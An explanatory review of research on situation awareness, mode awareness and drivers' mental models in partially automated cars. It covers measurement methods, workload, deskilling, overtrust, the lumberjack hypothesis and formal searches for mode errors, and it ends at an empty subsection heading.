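# Mode and situation awareness in partially automated driving, and whether keeping the driver engaged preserves them

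## What situation awareness, mode awareness and mental models are

In partially automated driving, the car steers and controls its own speed while a human driver supervises it and remains responsible for safety. Most people encounter it on the motorway, where two functions work together. Adaptive cruise control holds a speed the driver has chosen and slows the car to keep a gap behind slower traffic. Lane centering finds the lane markings with a camera and steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. With both on, a driver may cover many kilometres without having to press a pedal or turn the wheel.

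The driver still has to watch the road, judge what other road users are about to do, notice when the automation handles something badly, and step in, often without warning. *Mode Awareness and Automated Driving* (Kurpiers, Biebl and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that follows a track of tar on the road surface instead of the lane marking. The system reports no error, because the camera has found a line and the car is steering along it. In a silent failure like this, the automation stops working correctly without alerting the driver. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes silent failures from system limitations, which are declared gaps in what the system can do, such as sensors that may miss an object lying in the lane. Owners can often read about these limitations in the car's manual, but the difference hardly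 matters on the road, since the car carries on in both cases.

Engineers describe such systems with a scale from SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry. In partial automation (Level 2), the system both steers and controls speed, and the driver must supervise at all times. In conditional automation (Level 3), the system drives by itself under set conditions, detects its own limits, and issues a takeover request, a signal that the driver must resume control within a certain time. Until then, the driver may do something else. Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, point out that buyers can now get both levels in one car, and that some cars offer a hands-off variant of Level 2 in which the driver lets go of the wheel but must still supervise. These modes feel much alike because the car holds its lane and speed in all of them, but only Level 2, hands-off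 or not, requires the driver to supervise.

A driver in a partially automated car has to know what is happening on the road (situation awareness), which functions are active (mode awareness), and what those functions can and cannot do (the mental model). Some designers hope to keep all three accurate by keeping the driver physically involved, mainly through forces felt at the steering wheel. Judging whether this can work requires precise definitions, because a design that supports one of the three may not help another.

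### Situation awareness

The standard definition of situation awareness comes from the engineer Mica Endsley, who in 1995 described three levels: perceiving the elements of the surroundings, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) illustrate the levels with a sports car standing in a street with its front wheel turned. An approaching driver reaches the first level by noticing the wheel, the second by understanding that the car may be about to pull out, and the third by realising that they may have to brake.

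Each level depends on the one before it, and awareness can fail at any of them. A driver who is reading a message does not see the wheel. A learner may see it but not understand what it means. A more experienced driver may understand that the other driver wants to leave, but not predict that both cars will reach the same stretch of road at the same time. All three brake late, so an observer who saw only the braking could not tell which level had failed.

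Drivers project ahead over several timescales at once. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving*, divide driving into nested control loops: steering and speed corrections that take milliseconds to seconds, manoeuvres such as lane changes that take seconds to minutes, and route choices that take minutes to hours. A manual driver uses situation awareness in all of them. In the fastest loop, the driver looks alternately at the far and near road, moves the wheel, feels the result and looks again. Lane centering and adaptive cruise control take over most of this loop, while the driver keeps the slower ones and gains the task of supervising the automation.

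Authors disagree about what situation awareness covers. Kurpiers and colleagues include the state of the automation and the driver's own duties, so they treat mode awareness as the part of situation awareness that excludes knowledge of the surroundings. The narrower usage, in which situation awareness concerns the road and mode awareness concerns the car, is more useful here because a driver can be right about one and wrong about the other.

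### Modes and mode errors

A mode is the set of automated functions and settings active at a given moment. Adaptive cruise control on its own is one mode, adaptive cruise control with lane centering is another, and Level 3 driving is a third. Mode awareness is knowing which mode is active and which tasks it leaves to the driver.

The concept of mode error comes from research on office equipment. In *Errors in Human Performance*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research, Norman (1980) described how people used a Xerox copier with settings such as one-sided or two-sided copying. A common error was to believe that the task was in one mode when it was in another. Norman called this a mode error, which occurs when a system behaves differently depending on its state and the user's action does not suit the current state. Users checked the settings mainly when they wanted something unusual. Otherwise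 they assumed, often wrongly, that the machine was at its defaults.

Norman divided human error into mistakes, where a person forms the wrong intention, and slips, where the action departs from what the person meant to do. He classed mode errors as slips and attributed them to misclassifying the situation. The person is competent, and the action would have been right in the mode he or she had in mind, so practicing the action will not help much. The user needs to know which state the machine is in, and the error cannot occur on a machine with only one state.

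Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied airline pilots in the early 1990s, found that cockpit automation can change mode without any action by the pilot, whereas copiers and word processors change mode only when the user does something. The flight management system, a computer that can fly an airliner along a programmed route, also changes mode when the aircraft reaches a preset altitude, or to keep the pilot from putting the aircraft into an unsafe configuration. The aircraft can therefore end up in a mode the pilot doesn't expect. Sarter and Woods argued that mode awareness requires pilots not only to read the current setting correctly but also to track what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next.

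In one of their experiments, twenty airline pilots flew a simulated mission that included an aborted takeoff. Thirteen did not realise that the autothrottle was controlling engine thrust, so they did not disengage it. Another three could describe the active modes correctly in the debriefing but had not used that knowledge during the aborted takeoff. Only four responded correctly, and one of them explained that he had been following standard procedure, not acting on any understanding of the automation. The sample is small, but the experiment distinguishes between knowing how a system works, knowing what it is doing now, and doing the right thing.

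Cars have fewer modes than airliners, but they still have several, and their surroundings can trigger a change of mode. Both features make mode errors more likely, according to de Winter and colleagues. For example, lane centering may switch off by itself where the lane markings fade, while adaptive cruise control stays on.

*A systematic review of mode awareness measurements for automated driving* uses "mode confusion" to mean a wrong belief about the active mode and "mode error" to mean an action that would suit a different mode. A driver who thinks Level 3 is active when the car is in Level 2 is confused, and commits a mode error if they then pick up a book. A confused driver who keeps watching the road has made no error yet, and looks the same to an observer as a driver who knows which mode is active.

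### The mental model, and how the three come apart

A mental model is the driver's lasting understanding of what the automation does, when it fails, and how it reacts when the driver steers or brakes. It persists between drives, whereas mode awareness has to be renewed from minute to minute. Drivers build it from instruction, prior knowledge and experience with the system. Kurpiers and colleagues note that it need not be technically correct, so long as the driver understands how the system functions. For example, a driver doesn't need to know how radar works, but does need to know whether the car may fail to brake for a stationary van in the lane.

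The literature does not always separate lasting knowledge from knowledge of the moment. Several authors describe two types of mode awareness, which Plum and Shi label Type 1, general knowledge of the modes and what they do, and Type 2, knowledge of which mode is active now. Type 1 is lasting knowledge and belongs with the mental model.

Reading a display correctly is not enough to understand what a system is doing, as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shows. A relief valve stuck open while its indicator showed it closed, because, as Norman recounts, the indicator registered the signal sent to the valve and not the valve's position. The operators read the panel correctly, but to discover that the valve was open they would have had to test an implausible idea about the plant against scattered signs. A dashboard symbol has a similar limitation. It shows that lane centering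 is on, but the driver has to rely on a mental model for the rest, including whether lane centering can manage the bend ahead.

A driver can have any of the three kinds of knowledge while lacking another. A driver absorbed in a phone call may know the system well and know that both functions are on, but miss the brake lights two cars ahead. This driver has lost only situation awareness. Another driver sees those lights and foresees the gap closing, but waits for the car to slow down because they have forgotten that a tap on the brake pedal a minute earlier switched adaptive cruise control off. This driver understands the road and the system and is wrong only about the mode. A third driver watches the road, reads the display correctly and accepts the duty to supervise, but has a faulty mental model and believes that the car will brake for a broken-down van. This error is the hardest to spot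 because nothing the driver does looks wrong until the van appears.

Trust is a further complication because it is an attitude rather than knowledge. Kurpiers and colleagues observe that drivers may know a system's limits and still not watch for them, and that a very reliable system encourages this because its users rarely encounter those limits.

### Sharing control, trading control and the loop

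Designers who want to preserve this knowledge must first decide how the driver and the automation divide the work. The usual terms come from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who in 1978 distinguished sharing control, in which the human and the computer work on the same task at the same time, from trading control, in which they work on it at different times.

The distinction applies to each driving task separately, and de Winter and colleagues give examples. If the automation applies gentle forces to the steering wheel while the driver steers, and the driver works the pedals unaided, steering is shared and speed is manual. If the driver switches on adaptive cruise control, steering stays shared and speed becomes traded. If the car instead has an accelerator pedal that pushes back against the foot, both tasks are shared. Sharing control through forces that the driver can feel, follow or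 resist is called haptic shared control. The steering wheel stays directly coupled to the road wheels, so the driver feels what the automation is doing and can overrule it by pushing harder.

De Winter and colleagues follow a stricter definition of sharing, under which either party must be able, in the right conditions, to perform the task alone. A warning light does not qualify because the driver still does all the steering. The computer that stabilises certain military aircraft many times a second does not qualify either, because no pilot could do that job unaided.

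Many writers use the word "shared" more loosely. Pipkorn and colleagues describe control in today's driver assistance as shared between vehicle and driver at all times, meaning that both are needed. In Sheridan and Verplank's terms, a car that steers while its driver watches is trading control, even if the driver's hands rest on the wheel. Cooperative steering, in which lane centering stays on while the driver steers within the lane, comes closer to sharing. The debate between trading and sharing control is largely about which better avoids the known pitfalls of automation. De Winter and colleagues count six of these pitfalls and list the loss of situation and mode awareness first.

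The term "out of the loop" describes the driver's state rather than the system's design. It dates back to at least 1972, when it appeared in a US patent for automated aircraft control. By the 2010s, some researchers used it for drivers who had stopped steering and others for drivers who had stopped paying attention. Merat and colleagues, a working group from Europe, North America and Japan, at first disagreed among themselves about what the loop was, but settled on two criteria, physical control and monitoring. A driver is *in the loop* when physically controlling the vehicle and monitoring the driving situation, and *on the loop* when monitoring without physical control. A driver who is not monitoring is *out of the loop*, even when in physical control. A driver daydreaming at the wheel of an ordinary car is therefore out of the loop, while a driver who is monitoring a Level 2 system with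 their hands in their lap is on the loop.

Merat and colleagues treat these states as parts of a continuum. Their example is an automated system that steers but gives the driver continuous force feedback, which keeps the driver in the steering loop to some degree, though they do not say how much. Pipkorn and colleagues take hands on the wheel as a first sign of physical control, and add that nobody yet knows whether a driver must also apply torque or steer frequently to count as in the loop.

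On this account, monitoring requires a driver to attend to the road and understand how the situation will develop, including what the automated system is doing. The driver who holds the wheel, watches the road and wrongly expects the car to brake for the van appears to be in the loop, but is not, because he or she lacks this understanding. Driver engagement is similarly hard to judge, since it can be physical (hands), visual (eyes) or cognitive (understanding when to act), and only the first two are easy to see.

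### How researchers measure awareness

The most direct way to measure situation awareness is to interrupt drivers and ask what they know. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988, the experimenter freezes a simulator without warning, blanks the screens and asks about the scene, such as where the nearest car was, whether it was closing in and what it was about to do. The experimenter then compares the answers with the simulator's record. This tests what the driver knew at all three levels, but it also tests memory, and it requires a simulator because real traffic can't be frozen.

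The Situation-Present Assessment Method (SPAM) avoids the second problem. The experimenter asks questions while the task continues and the scene stays in view, and treats a quick answer as a sign that the driver already knew it or knew where to look. The drawback is that asking about the car behind makes the driver look in the mirror.

Questionnaires are easier to administer. Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues (2021), in *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation*, found that aviation researchers often use the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, in which people rate ten dimensions of their own awareness on seven-point scales. Refining the scale cannot make self-rating reliable for mode awareness, because a driver who is wrong about the mode does not know it and will sincerely report good awareness.

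Interviews can check whether drivers' knowledge is correct, but Kurpiers and colleagues explain that each way of timing them has a drawback. Questions during the drive distract the driver, and questions afterwards depend on memory. Asking questions both before and after the drive may change the mental model being measured, because people learn by reproducing what they know. Asking drivers to think aloud avoids memory lapses but may alter their thoughts.

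Other methods, such as eye tracking, do not rely on the driver's opinions. Eye trackers measure an attention ratio, which is the share of a drive phase that the driver spends looking at a chosen area. The ratio is hard to interpret alone, so researchers compare it with a manual drive. Kurpiers and colleagues reason that a Level 2 driver has the same duty to watch as a manual driver and should therefore show the same ratio. They cite a simulator study by Feldhütter and colleagues in which drivers looked at the centre of the road 89% of the time in manual driving, 51% in a first Level 2 drive, and 18% in a second.

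Finally, researchers can bring the system to its limit and see what the driver does. In the same simulator study, only 16% of drivers intervened before the car had left its track, and 29% had still not taken over by the time it had left the track completely. These results bear more directly on safety than a questionnaire score does.

Because every method has a weakness, Kurpiers and colleagues, who work at the carmaker BMW, propose combining them to measure both knowledge and behaviour. Participants receive instruction and then take a test of their mental model. They rate their own knowledge, name the main features of each system, match limits and duties to the right system, and identify symbols and buttons. After a familiarisation drive and a manual baseline, they complete a Level 2 drive, a Level 3 drive that ends in a takeover request, and another Level 2 drive. These three drives last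 roughly eight to ten minutes each. At the end of the last one, the car fails without warning and goes straight on where the road bends. Participants then have an interview and take a second knowledge test.

The sequence is a deliberate worst case. The automation works flawlessly until the end, and the Level 3 drive in the middle could lead drivers to keep doing things in Level 2 that only Level 3 allows. The authors admit that because the second Level 2 drive always comes last, part of any fall in attention may be due to tiredness, and they recommend a sleepiness rating to check for it. They also concede that nobody has validated the method as a whole, and that no accepted standard exists to validate it against.

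### Why a glance or a fast reaction does not show a belief

Mode awareness is a latent variable, a mental state that researchers cannot observe directly and have to infer from what they can observe. Plum and Shi, at Germany's Federal Highway and Transport Research Institute, argue that studies of driving make this inference too quickly. In their example, a driver in a Level 2 car receives a text message from a spouse and types a reply. The driver may believe that the car is in an automated mode that permits this, or may know that it is not and have decided that the reply matters more. The behavior is the same either way, but a clearer display would help only in the first case.

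Correct behaviour is also unreliable evidence of mode awareness. A driver with a wrong picture of the system may act correctly by coincidence or because the interface prompted the action. In Plum and Shi's tree of possibilities, only one of the paths to correct behaviour involves mode awareness, and only one of the paths to incorrect behaviour involves mode confusion.

Suppose that 100 people are driving in Level 2, and that 90 of them know it while 10 believe they are in Level 3. If 18 of the 90 and 8 of the 10 send texts, a researcher who counted all 26 as cases of mode confusion would be wrong about more than two thirds of them. To do better, the researcher would have to know how often drivers who know they are in Level 2 text anyway, which a camera pointed at the driver cannot measure. Plum and Shi list calculating such probabilities as future work.

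They also hold that a driver without mode awareness is unlikely to behave correctly, since this could happen only by chance. That seems too strong. Many people would watch the road in Level 3 out of habit or distrust, and a person who did so while mistaking Level 2 for Level 3 would pass every behavioural test. Kurpiers and colleagues allow for this when they warn that continuing to watch the road in Level 3 does not show that a driver is confused about the mode.

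Gaze is also an imperfect measure of awareness. The fall from 89% to 18% in the simulator study almost certainly reflects some neglect of the road, but boredom, fatigue and misplaced trust would all produce it in drivers who knew exactly which mode they were in. Looking at the road more is not always better either. Pipkorn and colleagues report on test-track experiments in which drivers supervised a highly reliable system for 30 minutes before an obstacle appeared in their lane. Drivers who paid little attention to the road ahead were more likely to crash, and so were those whose gaze was unusually concentrated on the centre of the road. A driver watching the road may be ready to act or may be waiting to see the car deal with the problem.

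The drivers' accounts after those experiments point to the second possibility. Of those who crashed, 95% reported that they had expected the automation to act, although the experimenters had told them beforehand that it might not. These accounts may not reflect what the drivers believed before the crash, because a person who has just hit an obstacle has a reason to say that the car should have avoided it. Still, they point to a possible false belief, that the automation would act, which the gaze data and reaction times could not reveal.

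A fast reaction is just as ambiguous, because it may come from a driver who foresaw the failure, a skilled driver who was surprised by it, or one who happened to be looking the right way. The pilot who handled the aborted takeoff correctly by following procedure would have scored perfectly on any performance measure. To find out what drivers believe, researchers have to ask them, preferably about specific situations and before anything has gone wrong, and then compare the answers with what the drivers do.

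Few studies have followed drivers for long enough to see such beliefs form. Dönmez Özkan and colleagues reviewed 103 papers on mode awareness in cars, aircraft and robots and found that most experiments took place in simulators or laboratories. They found only one long-term study in natural conditions, which followed Tesla drivers for six months. Definitions of mode awareness are still unsettled, and Plum and Shi (2026) present their survey of the field, *Systematic Literature Review on Mode Awareness Definitions and Measures in Automated Driving*, as work in progress.

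## How supervising automation weakens the driver's awareness

Psychologists had identified most of the problems with supervising automation long before carmakers sold cars that steer. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge observed that designers who think the operator is unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator then has to monitor the automation and take over when it fails, and both jobs are hardest for a person who has stopped doing the work. Engineers installed the automation because it does the job better than the operator, yet they expect the operator to judge whether it is working properly and to take over just when something is wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

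A person who controls an industrial plant by hand keeps in mind the predictions and decisions they have already made about it, rather than the raw readings. Bainbridge called this working storage, which is close to what Endsley later called situation awareness. It takes time to build, so operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over quickly from automation, such as a driver with a few seconds to take over from lane centering in a bend, has no such preparation and must act on very little information.

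Supervising automation also weakens long-term knowledge. People quickly recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Without practice, they forget much of what they learn in a classroom. Bainbridge mentioned a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. The most reliable systems may need the most operator training because they give operators the least practice. Yet car buyers get hardly any training. For *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, Banks, Eriksson and colleagues had twelve people drive a Tesla on public roads with only a brief introduction to Autopilot, the car's partial automation, because dealers offer new customers no extra training.

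Bainbridge thought that if a process can fail within seconds and without warning, the response has to be automatic rather than human, because the operator's working storage is no help. If engineers cannot make that response reliable, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. A car that steers towards a barrier may leave the driver only seconds to react, yet partial automation relies on the driver to do so.

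In their debate over sharing and trading control, de Winter and colleagues group these difficulties into six pitfalls that can occur when a person hands over a task and then supervises it: loss of situation and mode awareness, deskilling, unbalanced mental workload, behavioural adaptation, misuse and disuse. They agree on these pitfalls but disagree sharply about the remedy.

### Low workload and wandering attention

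Workload is the easiest of these changes to measure. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (De Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) combined 32 studies, nearly all in simulators, in which drivers rated their workload. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the ratings averaged 43.5 for manual driving, 38.6 with adaptive cruise control, and 22.7 when the car also steered. Compared with manual driving, drivers in 12 studies completed 12% more tasks on an in-car screen with adaptive cruise control, and 161% more when the car also steered.

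Automating the steering makes so much more difference because a driver who steers has to look at the road and make a correction at least every three seconds. Adaptive cruise control leaves that routine in place, but once the car steers too, nothing in the physical task requires the driver to look at the road. In a simulator study by Carsten and colleagues, drivers looked at the road 72% of the time in manual driving and 53% of the time when the car controlled both speed and steering.

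Low workload becomes a problem when the automation fails. According to Bainbridge, even a highly motivated person cannot stay alert for more than about thirty minutes to a display that hardly ever changes. Traffic changes more often than that, so this limit probably applies less to watching the road than to watching for a failure of the automation, which may not come for months. Drowsiness can set in before thirty minutes. In one simulator experiment, drivers took 1.73 seconds to respond to a red lamp during automated driving and 1.06 seconds during manual driving, and many complained of feeling drowsy in sessions of only about ten minutes. In a test-track experiment, 8 of 30 people fell asleep in an automated car although the experimenters had told them that its steering might fail.

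When the automation fails, workload jumps because the driver has to work out what has gone wrong, rebuild a picture of the traffic and control the car all at once. De Winter and colleagues therefore call the workload unbalanced, not simply low. Young and Stanton (1997), in *Automotive automation*, reported early simulator results in which a significant proportion of drivers could not effectively reclaim control after a failure. De Winter, Stanton and colleagues (2016), in *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation*, found that imperfect automation reduced mental and physical demands, but that automated speed control frustrated drivers more than manual control. Drivers responded quickly to a crossing pedestrian or a braking car, but often missed a failure of the automation when their car was moving slowly.

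Situation awareness and mode awareness both depend on looking. A supervising driver who looks at the road less often has less information for predicting what other cars will do, and one who seldom looks at the dashboard may miss a change of mode. Barnard and Lai found that drivers noticed 63% of the sheep, police cars and other objects that suddenly appeared at the roadside during automated driving, compared with 77% during manual driving. Those percentages come from only six participants, who also had visual tasks to do, so the difference shows the combined effect of automation and distraction.

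The Tesla drivers illustrate how a driver can lose mode awareness while paying attention to traffic. One driver took both hands off the wheel as soon as Autopilot came on and appeared to be watching the surroundings. After 60 seconds, the driver did not notice a message on the display to put hands on the wheel. A tone sounded 15 seconds later, and the driver looked confused and did nothing until the safety driver in the passenger seat explained. Banks and colleagues call it a paradox of such systems that a driver relieved of steering may see more of the road but less of the display. They counted five cases of mode confusion among four of the twelve drivers in journeys of about 40 minutes. This rate may be higher than in ordinary use because the experimenters kept prompting drivers to hand over and resume control, so the mode changed more often.

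### Skills that drivers stop practising

Bainbridge explained how deskilling, the loss of manual skill through lack of practice, also affects awareness. An experienced operator can settle a process with a few well-timed adjustments, but one who is out of practice overcorrects and makes it swing back and forth. The operator then cannot easily tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from their own control. A driver who is out of practice and takes the wheel after a fault could have the same difficulty working out what the car is doing.

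The best numbers come from a laboratory task in which Ammons and colleagues (1958) trained 300 people, half for one hour and half for eight, to keep a model aeroplane level and pointing straight ahead while disturbances pushed it off target. The participants were tested again after gaps of between one day and two years. De Winter and colleagues combined the results for those who had waited a year or more and found that, for about the first 15 minutes of retesting, they performed worse than at the end of training, but then recovered. This is encouraging for someone returning to manual driving after a long break, but the recovery is too slow to help a driver who must avoid a collision immediately. Other research suggests that people retain tracking skills such as steering quite well and forget step-by-step procedures sooner.

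There is little direct evidence that automation causes deskilling, in cars or elsewhere. An experiment would have to compare people who use automation with people who do without it for a long time, and few would agree to do without it, so researchers have mostly relied on correlations. In one flight simulator study, short-haul pilots had better manual skills than long-haul pilots, who presumably make fewer landings each year. But the two groups flew different types of aircraft, and the long-haul pilots may have had less practice to begin with. For cars, the evidence is largely anecdotal. In interviews, for example, some Tesla owners said they felt uncomfortable or somewhat scared when they had to drive a car without automation again. Most owners of partially automated cars still steer through towns and car parks, so their breaks from manual driving are much shorter than those in the aeroplane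 experiment. Deskilling is plausible for drivers, particularly those who learn to drive with automation, but nobody has yet measured it properly.

### Speed, trust and checking

Apart from those involving the driver's state (workload, skill and awareness), the pitfalls concern how drivers choose to use the automation. These choices also affect what drivers know.

Behavioural adaptation happens when people respond to a safety feature in ways its designers did not intend, and so lose some of the benefit. For example, ships fitted with radar in the mid-twentieth century sailed faster through busy waters. Hoedemaeker and Brookhuis (1998) found that people in a driving simulator drove faster with adaptive cruise control than without it. Drivers can also speed up when forces on the steering wheel guide them. At higher speeds, they have less time to notice each hazard and work out what it will do.

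Drivers can also use the effort they save for activities unrelated to driving. In the simulator study by Carsten and colleagues, they used a DVD player 2.6% of the time in manual driving, 4.0% with adaptive cruise control and 32.5% when the car also steered. The last figure needs some caution because the 2014 review by de Winter and colleagues classed every system that both steers and controls speed as highly automated driving, which they describe elsewhere as not requiring constant monitoring. Watching a film would be acceptable in such a car but dangerous in a Level 2 one. Field trials of adaptive cruise control alone gave conflicting results. An analysis of 416 driving events in a European trial found that drivers were about three times as likely to take up other activities with the system on, but in a trial with 66 drivers, such activities took up 19% of the time whether the system was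 on or off.

Misuse means relying on automation more than its reliability justifies. It usually results from overtrust, which grows when the automation rarely fails. *How Automation Level and System Reliability Influence Driver Performance* (Radlmayr, Weinbeer and colleagues, 2018), cited by De Winter and colleagues, compared automation with 100% reliability, automation with 50% reliability, and manual driving. It measured time to collision, the seconds left before impact if neither vehicle changes course or speed. Drivers who had experienced perfect reliability braked with less time left, perhaps because they assumed the car would handle the situation.

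Overtrust is especially damaging to the driver's mental model because it reduces the checking that could correct the model. A driver who trusts the car too much misses the late braking or the drift towards a lane marking that would have exposed the car's limits, and keeps the false belief until a failure is too large to overlook. Similarly, Bahner and colleagues found that among people supervising a simulated spacecraft life-support system, those who more often followed the computer's wrong advice were also less likely to check it against the raw sensor data.

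Experiencing failures can correct a driver's mental model of the automation. Young (2000) exposed 44 simulator drivers to failures that occurred, without any obvious warning, just as the car in front began to brake. In the first trial 16 of them responded, and in the second 36 did. A survey found that owners of cars with adaptive cruise control became more aware of its limitations the longer they had it. But good engineering makes failures rare, so drivers get few chances to learn from them. Bainbridge rejected making automation fail more often because operators would then stop trusting it. In a car, deliberate failures would also be dangerous.

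Drivers can also trust automation too little and fail to use it where it would help, which is called disuse. False alarms are a common cause, and designers cannot eliminate them because a warning made less sensitive may go off too late. During the Tesla study, the car gave a collision warning about a vehicle waiting in a right-turn lane, where a manual driver would have seen no danger. The driver, who had both hands on the wheel, immediately overrode Autopilot and did not switch it on again for the rest of the journey. Manual driving may keep such a driver well aware of the road, but the driver's mental model of the automation stops developing after one bad experience.

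### The lumberjack hypothesis

If people lose awareness by relying on automation, then better automation may make its own rare failures worse. Christopher Wickens, an aviation psychologist, and others call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. A higher degree of automation, which roughly means that the automation does more of the work, should improve performance and reduce workload as long as the automation works. When it fails, performance should suffer more than it would have with less automation, because the operator has lost situation awareness.

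Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, describe their test of the idea, which combined 18 experiments from various fields. More automation was associated with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with poorer situation awareness and poorer performance after a failure. They concede their critics' point that few of the experiments involved real operators in complex working conditions.

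Two of those critics, Jamieson and Skraaning, tried to fill that gap in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Professional operators worked through test procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator, either by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation handled the problem no worse, and their measured situation awareness was better. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model is of little use to designers of complex systems.

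Wickens and colleagues have a professional stake in the model, but their main objection is a good one. The valve failed while the computer support kept working, and support designed to help with faults should have helped with this one. To test the hypothesis, the support itself would have had to stop working or give wrong advice. The experimenters measured awareness by asking operators which plant readings were important, which a well-trained person could answer without knowing their current values. The experiment also had no measure of routine performance, and perhaps too few crews to detect a difference. The operators reported feeling more out of the loop with more automation. None of this proves the hypothesis for complex work, and Wickens and colleagues call the question open.

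The evidence from driving is mixed too. In *Semi-automated versus highly automated driving in critical situations caused by automation failures*, Strand, Nilsson and their co-authors tested 36 people in a moving simulator. The car in front braked hard, and the automation failed without warning. Among drivers using only adaptive cruise control, 22% passed the point at which they could no longer avoid a collision, compared with 43% of those whose car had also been steering. This fits the hypothesis, but Young's experiment found a negligible difference, with 27 of the 44 drivers responding when adaptive cruise control failed and 25 when a system that also steered failed. Whether those drivers had already experienced a failure mattered far more than how much of the driving was automated.

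Even if the hypothesis is right, more automation may still be safer. Suppose one system fails every 1,000 kilometres and its drivers mishandle one failure in ten, while a more capable system fails every 10,000 kilometres and its drivers mishandle four in ten. The second group handles each failure worse, but has a mishandled failure every 25,000 kilometres instead of every 10,000. The hypothesis does imply that the driver of the more capable system is a weaker safeguard than the designer may assume. According to slides published by NASA, transparency, which lets people see what the automation is doing, can reduce the harm by supporting situation awareness.

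### When automation improves awareness

Automation can sometimes make drivers more aware, because a driver who no longer has to steer or work the pedals has attention to spare and may use it to watch the road. The 2014 review by de Winter and colleagues found several experiments in which this happened. When Ma and Kaber froze a simulator and questioned drivers about the scene, those using adaptive cruise control scored 83% and manual drivers scored 68%. In a follow-up study, the scores were 77% and 52%. In a real military vehicle, drivers told to look out for barrels, cones and other targets spotted 47% of them while the vehicle followed a convoy automatically, and 39% while driving it themselves.

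The reviewers explain the conflicting results by what drivers did with their spare attention. Drivers who were instructed or motivated to watch for objects could become more aware than manual drivers, while those occupied with other tasks became less aware. This seems right, and it means that supervising automation is likely, but not certain, to reduce awareness. Drivers can also use the automation sensibly if they understand it. In a simulator study by Kircher and colleagues, 29 drivers generally took control when the automation was about to reach its limits and left it on when it could handle the situation.

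The favourable results also have limits. Soldiers searching for targets have a reason to look around that a commuter lacks, and a driver who notices a cone may still not realise that the car is about to follow the wrong line and hit it. The Tesla drivers' neglect of their display suggests that awareness of the road can improve while mode awareness gets worse. The experiments whose workload scores the reviewers combined lasted an hour on average and three hours at most, so they offer little evidence on whether drivers would stay motivated through months of uneventful commuting.

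## What drivers get wrong about which mode is active

Drivers lose track of which mode is active for four main reasons. They may not notice that a function has switched off. They may override one function, by steering or pressing a pedal, and misjudge how this affects the other function. Two modes may feel too alike to tell apart. Drivers may also carry habits that suit a highly automated mode into a less automated one.

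### A car with three states

The table below describes a hypothetical car in which one button switches on both adaptive cruise control and lane centering. "Steers firmly" means turning the wheel hard enough to override lane centering.

| State | Who controls speed | Who steers | If the driver brakes | If the driver presses the accelerator | If the driver steers firmly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | Driver | Driver | No change | No change | No change |
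| Cruise control only | Car | Driver | Changes to manual driving | Driver controls speed until releasing the pedal | No change |
| Cruise control and lane centering | Car | Car | Changes to manual driving | Driver controls speed until releasing the pedal; car keeps steering | Changes to cruise control only |

Suppose a driver, Ana, thinks of the automation as either on or off, and expects the car to keep steering after she overrides it. She swerves around some debris, which switches lane centering off, but the car still holds its speed and she notices no difference. At the next bend she waits for the car to turn, and it runs wide. Her mental model merges two modes, cruise control with lane centering and cruise control alone. This is a mode error, because waiting would have been right in the mode she thought was active.

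Ben expects firm steering to switch off both steering assistance and cruise control, as braking does. He steers firmly onto an exit road and keeps his feet off the pedals so that the car will slow down. Only the steering assistance switches off, and Ben mistakes driving with cruise control alone for manual driving. Because cruise control is still on, the car enters the curve at motorway speed.

### Searching a design for mode errors

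In 2002, Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, and separately the computer scientist John Rushby, turned this kind of comparison into a formal check. They described both the machine and the user's mental model as sets of states, with rules for how each input changes the state. An analyst or a program can then apply the same inputs to both descriptions and look for any sequence that makes them differ in an important way.

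Ana's car has three states and her mental model has two, so there are six possible pairs. The search starts with manual driving and the belief "off". Pressing the button turns both functions on and changes her belief to "on", which is correct. Steering firmly then leaves only cruise control on, but her belief stays "on", so she wrongly thinks the car is still steering. The search returns these two inputs as the sequence that produced the mismatch. The other three pairs never occur. Braking always removes the mismatch, because Ana's mental model and the car follow the same rule for the brake. The same search for Ben finds a mismatch about speed after the same two inputs.

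Rushby demonstrated the method on the MD-88 airliner's autopilot. In a known incident, the crew changed a setting while the autopilot was levelling off at their chosen altitude. The change cancelled the levelling-off, and the aircraft climbed past that altitude. Rushby's program found this kind of surprise automatically by comparing the autopilot with a simple mental model of it.

Degani and Heymann also checked whether the display and the manual give users enough information to predict what the machine will do. Users need to follow only the differences that matter for their task, not every internal state. For example, a driver needs to know whether the car is steering, but not whether cruise control measures the gap by radar or by camera. Their method also finds state changes that the user does not know about, and changes that the user expects but the machine never makes.

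Such a search can find every disagreement between a car and a mental model that an analyst supplies, but it doesn't show how many drivers hold that model or how often they will encounter the mismatch. Those numbers matter because a design that suits one driver may confuse another. If lane centering came back on by itself after firm steering, Ana would be right, but Ben would think he was driving manually while the car controlled both speed and steering. If firm steering switched both functions off, Ben would be right and Ana would be wrong about both.

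### Overruling one function and misjudging the other

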